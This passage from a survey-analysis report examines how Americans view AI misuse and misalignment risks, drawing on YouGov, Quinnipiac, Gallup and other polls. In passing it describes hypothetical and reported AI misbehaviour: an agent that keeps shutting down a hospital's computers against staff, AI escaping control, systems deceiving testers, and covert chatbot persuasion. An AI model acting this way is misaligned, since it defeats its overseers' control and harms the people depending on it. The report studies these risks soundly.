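Another option is to campaign for the rules themselves. Engagious found in its first round that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation". *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 Americans, also supports this approach. Fear raised people's sense of the risk and their support for a pause in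 AI development, but explaining that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for support of regulation in general. Such support may not make people rank AI higher, which is what Trippenbach and colleagues set out to do.

### How long the effects last

None of the studies above measured worry about AI again weeks later. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the observatory did not check whether they persisted in its own participants.

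Experiments on other political subjects give a rough guide to how long persuasion lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view of a political issue, and 36–42% of the effect remained a month later. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers recontacted 2,782 people, typically ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI system's effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

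If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate, the rise of 0.25 points would shrink to about 0.1 after a month and less than 0.04 after ten months. The real figures could be lower, because a conversation holds people's attention longer than five headlines do. They could also be higher if later news kept reminding people of what they had read.

### One experiment and months of news

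An experiment can overstate the effect of news because participants have to read what they are given. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared persuasion inside a survey with persuasion outside one, using arguments about a universal basic income. In the survey, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to change about 21 votes in 100. When an AI assistant covertly added similar arguments to people's conversations over eight weeks, the estimated change was one vote in 100, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. News about AI is more open than this, but it also competes with everything else people read, and many will skip it.

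Experiments can also miss effects that build up slowly. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, the group that read nothing had already lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction by 2024, so the experiment measured only the effect of reading five more. It could not measure the effects of conversations with friends, or of an actual incident that makes old warnings easier to believe.

The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked the slower change by asking Americans on Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, after what the organisation calls the "rogue AI summer". The last two surveys had 300 people each, which gives a margin of error of about seven points for the difference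 between them, so the ten-point rise is probably real among Prolific users. But Prolific users don't represent the country well. Much of the research on attitudes to AI, including Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, takes place on Prolific, so some regular participants may have learned to think of AI from the surveys themselves.

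## Which steps of the two arguments the public accepts

A message can make people more worried without convincing them of the argument for worrying. Pollsters seldom ask separately about each step of the misuse argument (M1 to M3) or the misalignment argument (A1 to A4), so most of the evidence comes from questions written for other purposes. The table gives the closest result among Americans for each step.

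| Step | Closest result | Does it test the step? |
|---|---|---|
| M1. AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lacked them | 63% say AI could soon be used dangerously, for instance for weapons or blackmail | Partly |
| M2. Some of those people will use these abilities | 69% are concerned about AI making crime easier | No |
| M3. Safeguards and defences will not stop them all | 73% say AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | Partly |
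| A1. AI will match or exceed human ability | 54% say AI is already more intelligent than people or is likely to become so | Yes |
| A2. Its goals can differ from those its makers intended | 76% of one newspaper's self-selected readers expect AI to develop objectives nobody specified | No |
| A3. It may resist or escape control | 63% think AI is likely to become too advanced for people to control | Partly |
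| A4. The result could be catastrophic | 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely | Partly |

### The misuse argument

Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for an American advocacy group, asked the question closest to M1. It asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Someone who had read about a chatbot threatening its users could say yes without thinking of weapons. The question also doesn't specify who would use the AI. M1 is about people who could not have built a weapon before, but a respondent could say yes while thinking of a government that already has nuclear weapons and uses AI to improve them.

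Americans seem to accept one part of M1, that AI knows a great deal. In YouGov's July 2026 survey *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 44% said AI was better than people at answering factual questions and 18% said it was worse. In a YouGov poll that spring, only 26% said AI was better than professionals at scientific research. Doubting AI's ability to do science is no reason to reject M1, because a novice could get dangerous help from a system that knows less than an expert.

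No good survey has measured how likely the public thinks it is that someone will attempt mass murder with AI's help, so M2 is untested. The 69% who were concerned about AI making crime easier may have had fraud in mind. In YouGov's early 2026 survey on technology in general, 90% of Americans trusted themselves to use technology responsibly, 57% trusted "individual people" and 28% trusted foreign governments. This is only slight evidence about M2, because M2 requires only a few attackers and even a person who trusts nearly everyone can accept it. M2 is probably the least controversial step of the argument, but that is a guess based on common knowledge about crime and war.

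The best evidence that the public accepts M3 is widespread distrust of the companies that build the safeguards. Reuters reports that 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough, and that most people had limited confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Gallup asked about any business that uses AI, and found that the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

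Many people may have formed this opinion recently. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked in April 2025 whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, 5% said yes, 37% said no and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. Seventeen months later, only about 2% gave no opinion on the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ, though, and it is easier to say whether one trusts an executive than whose interests an industry represents.

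Distrust of companies is also different from accepting M3. A person can think that executives are greedy and still expect the police to catch any terrorist in time. M3 also covers defences that AI companies don't run, such as checks on DNA orders and monitoring for disease outbreaks, and none of these polls asked about them.

### Whether AI will surpass people

A1 has the best data of any step. YouGov has repeatedly asked how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". The figures for April 2023 are based on the assumption that YouGov listed the answers in the same order as in a similar question the year before.

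| Answer | April 2023 | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| **Total accepting the claim** | **63%** | **60%** | **54%** |
| Not very likely or not likely at all | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% | 19% |

Belief in A1 has therefore fallen while AI has become much more capable. The nine-point fall since 2023 is more than twice its margin of error, which is about four points because the first survey had 20,810 respondents. The six-point fall between the 2025 and 2026 surveys only just exceeds its margin of 5.5 points. Belief may have fallen because people who use chatbots see them make mistakes, or because people who have come to dislike AI are reluctant to call it intelligent.

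The noun in the question also affects the answers. When YouGov asked about "computers" in April 2022, 15% said computers were already more intelligent than humans, a higher share than in any wave of the AI series above. YouGov has since reported that this share has doubled. YouGov also asks about "robots" in a separate series. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists eleven waves of that series since January 2021, each with just over 1,000 adults. Respondents choose among statements such as that robots "will be able to" or "will never be able to" surpass human intelligence. Like the "could" questions on extinction, this measures belief in a possibility, so the results are not comparable with the AI series.

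The word "eventually" hides a long wait. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov also asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, both now and a decade from now. Adding up the answers "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal" gives the share who think AI matches or exceeds people, which is what A1 requires:

| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
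| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

Driving had the largest increase of the 22 tasks, at 12 points. For most of the others, people expected AI to be barely better in 2036 than in 2026. Many of the 54% who accept A1 must therefore either expect AI to overtake people much later or mean something other than these tasks by intelligence. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually, although some respondents thought technical limits or governments would prevent it.

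Respondents to the 2018 survey had higher expectations, giving a 54% chance that AI would outperform people at most work within ten years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* shows that the survey compared AI with the median person. That is an easier target than a professional, which may explain part of the difference.

Americans were split in July 2026 on whether AI could already think as well as people. In YouGov's poll that month, 33% said AI could think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. The answers depended on the comparison, since 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans each tended to say AI was better at thinking than members of the other party, so some respondents were clearly judging the people rather than the AI. Gallup asked about driving, financial, medical and other tasks in both 2023 and 2026.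 Americans who said AI was worse than people at these tasks still outnumbered those who said it was better in 2026, although the share who said "worse" had shrunk for most of the tasks.

### Goals, control and catastrophe

A2, the step about unintended goals, distinguishes misalignment from other dangers, but no good survey has tested whether the public accepts it. The 2018 survey item on value alignment did not cover whether AI could form goals of its own.

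The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, surveyed its readers by email and social media on 6–7 May 2026 and received 1,063 responses. Pointer (2026), in *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 76% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans have not explicitly specified, 79% that AI systems will at some point act in ways that conflict with human interests, and 73% that they will produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. The respondents chose to take part, and people who are worried about AI have more reason to respond.

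A habit of agreeing with statements cannot explain all of the poll's results, because 69% disagreed with the statement that humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI. These readers seem to have meant what they said, but they do not represent the country, or even American conservatives.

The wording would need revision before a national pollster could use it. An AI system that books a holiday might decide for itself to compare prices first, which is a harmless objective that nobody specified. A system could also act against human interests because its owner told it to. A better question would describe a case like the coin experiment and ask how likely it is that a powerful system would learn the wrong goal without its makers noticing.

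Survey questions about AI's character are related to A2 but don't directly measure whether people accept it. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of respondents had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. They might think it has bad values or just that it is bad at ethics. In the same survey, 40% said that some AI systems were already conscious or would probably or definitely become so. But an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to have a goal, since a chess program tries to win and presumably feels nothing.

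On A3, 63% of Americans in Yahoo's October 2025 poll thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, slightly more than the share who accepted A1 in either of YouGov's last two surveys. The two results can both be right, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are. But Yahoo's question combined the two steps, so someone who answered "unlikely" could have been rejecting either one.

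Worry about control also appears to have become more intense. The share of Americans who were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% in YouGov's March 2025 survey to 57% a year later. The shares very concerned about harmful weapons (42% to 44%) and about AI making crime easier (40% to 39%) hardly changed. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large rise in worry about oversight, but several unrelated worries also rose, including one about mental health.

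Pollsters have asked how likely catastrophe is, but not how likely it would be *if* AI escaped control, so it is hard to tell whether people reject A4 or an earlier step. In Yahoo's poll, 63% called loss of control likely and 53% called the destruction of humanity likely, so at least one adult in ten expected the first but not the second. Jain's 27% for extinction is much lower. But even if far fewer people called catastrophe likely than called loss of control likely, that would not show that they reject A4. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would put loss of control at 51% and catastrophe at 41%. They would call only loss of control likely, despite thinking that it would probably end in catastrophe.

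### What could make an "autonomous" agent dangerous

The third of Americans who told Quinnipiac University Poll that autonomous AI agents were their greater concern could have had at least three different causes of harm in mind. Imagine that an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers:

- **Misalignment.** The hospital's supplier trained the agent to save electricity. It learned to do so at any cost, and it switches the computers off again whenever staff turn them on.
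- **Malfunction.** A software fault gives the agent the wrong list of unused computers. It stops as soon as someone corrects the list.
- **A human's instructions.** An extortionist told the agent to shut down the network and keep it down until the hospital pays.

A newspaper could describe all three cases as an attack by an autonomous agent, but the remedies have little in common. The supplier would need better training methods in one case and ordinary software testing in another. In the third, the police would need to find the extortionist. Only the misaligned agent fits the argument from A1 to A4. The extortionist's agent is a case of misuse, though a respondent who read about it might well choose the answer about agents.

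The July break-in at Hugging Face does not show which of these possibilities people have in mind. Reuters reports that neither company knew about it at first, which makes a direct order to attack unlikely. Readers could still think that the agents wanted something, or that a badly designed test went wrong.

### Has the public understood the misalignment argument?

Several survey results suggest that the public understands the misalignment argument. More than half of Americans accept that AI is likely to surpass people in intelligence (A1), and more than half that it is likely to pass beyond their control (A3). In a Rutgers survey in the summer of 2026, 72% of adults said they had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job application or a prisoner's parole without human supervision. Epoch Times readers are an unusual sample, but their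 answers were consistent with each other, as 76% expected AI to have objectives nobody specified and 69% doubted that people will keep control of it. A person can also see why a powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous without knowing how engineers train AI systems.

Belief in A1 fell from 60% to 54% between YouGov's survey of March 2025 and the one a year later, while concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 45%. This suggests that worry about extinction doesn't rest mainly on the argument, since it would then tend to fall when people came to doubt a premise. But A1 may not be strictly necessary to the argument, or the people who still believed it may have become more worried. National totals can't rule out the second explanation, though individual respondents' answers could.

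Party politics raises a similar doubt. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell YouGov that AI was better at thinking than most of the public figures on its list, yet worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals and not among conservatives. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026 and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, leaving the national figure unchanged at 46%. Nothing in the misalignment argument would lead the two parties to swap positions, but a new president who favours rapid AI development might. However, people are not simply repeating a party line. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%) to do better.

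Most people also know little about how AI works. Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The quiz did not cover misalignment, and someone who scores badly on it could still follow an argument about AI's dangers. But the results suggest that people who answer "likely" in a survey may not have a detailed theory in mind.

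Films, a popular explanation for the public's fears, may well supply the pictures people have in mind, and Ortutay and Sanders describe AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". But films about murderous machines are decades old, so they cannot explain recent changes such as the jump between 2022 and 2023 in the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. Headlines explain that jump better, although Americans' concern was already rising before the break-in and the resignation of 2026.

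Distrust of AI companies probably matters more than films do. In YouGov interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, 32% of interviewees talked in their own words about corporate responsibility, a theme that included developers' profit motives and openness, and mostly in negative terms. Pointer reports that 91% of the Epoch Times readers agreed that competition makes companies less likely to slow down for safety.

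But distrust of AI companies can also support the misalignment argument. Suppose a man has never heard of the coin experiment but thinks that AI companies rush their products and hide their mistakes. He has a sensible reason to expect a system to do something its makers didn't intend, and to doubt that they would tell anyone in time. He also has a reason to expect poor safeguards against terrorists. Because his distrust supports both arguments, a poll that measures it cannot show which danger he fears.

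On balance, the surveys show that many Americans accept claims resembling A1 and A3, but pollsters have hardly asked about A2, the step that connects them, so we don't know whether most people accept the argument as a whole. The partisan reversal suggests that much of the change since 2024 has come from politics and attitudes to the people in charge of AI.

### Whether policy views separate the two dangers

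Most Americans would accept slower AI progress in return for safety rules. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. On another question, which gave four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

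Other polls found similar but smaller majorities. Labow reports that 64% of 2,140 adults in a probability sample, surveyed on 24–28 September, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In the Reuters poll, 55% said slower development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In the same poll, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries.

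Banning more powerful AI systems is much less popular than regulating them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for such standards, but it included the counterargument in each question and made people choose between two policies, which reduces the bias from respondents' tendency to agree.

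These answers don't show which danger people want to prevent. People who fear only bioterrorism and people who fear only runaway AI would both support safety standards, and people who fear neither might too. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which is also a good reason to think AI is moving too fast. Gallup found in 2025 that large majorities in both parties wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant slower development, but it did not ask respondents which rules they meant.

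Some measures do address one danger more than the other:

| Measure | Main danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking orders for made-to-order DNA | Misuse | An attacker still needs physical materials |
| Making AI refuse dangerous requests | Misuse | It keeps help from people who intend harm |
| Testing whether a system deceives its testers | Misalignment | A system with the wrong goals could otherwise appear safe |
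| Making sure people can shut a system down | Misalignment | This matters most when the system no longer obeys |
| Protecting models from theft | Both | It keeps them from criminals and makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere |
| Reporting serious incidents | Both | Regulators learn about attacks and about unexpected behaviour |
| Independent safety standards | Both | The effect depends on what the standards cover |
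| Slowing or pausing development | Both | It delays more powerful systems but leaves existing ones in use |

The poll questions closest to a misalignment policy are about control. According to the AI Policy Institute, voters of both parties say companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. About eight in ten adults in Labow's survey also wanted the government to make human control a priority. But people can support these measures without believing A2, because an off switch is also useful when a system breaks down or a criminal takes it over.

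None of these polls included an equivalent question about misuse, such as one about DNA checks or limits on what chatbots may explain. The nearest evidence concerns blame for smaller harms. In YouGov's spring survey, 49% said that if someone uses an AI system to create defamatory content, both the user and the company that made the system should be legally responsible, while 25% would blame only the user and 18% only the company. For content that encourages people to harm themselves, 51% would blame both. About half the public therefore sees even misuse as partly the company's fault, and may want the same rules for companies whether the danger comes from the user or the system.

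People who call for a halt mainly because they fear misuse may expect too much of it. A halt would give governments time to improve their defences and would delay attackers' access to more capable models, but it would not affect open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded.
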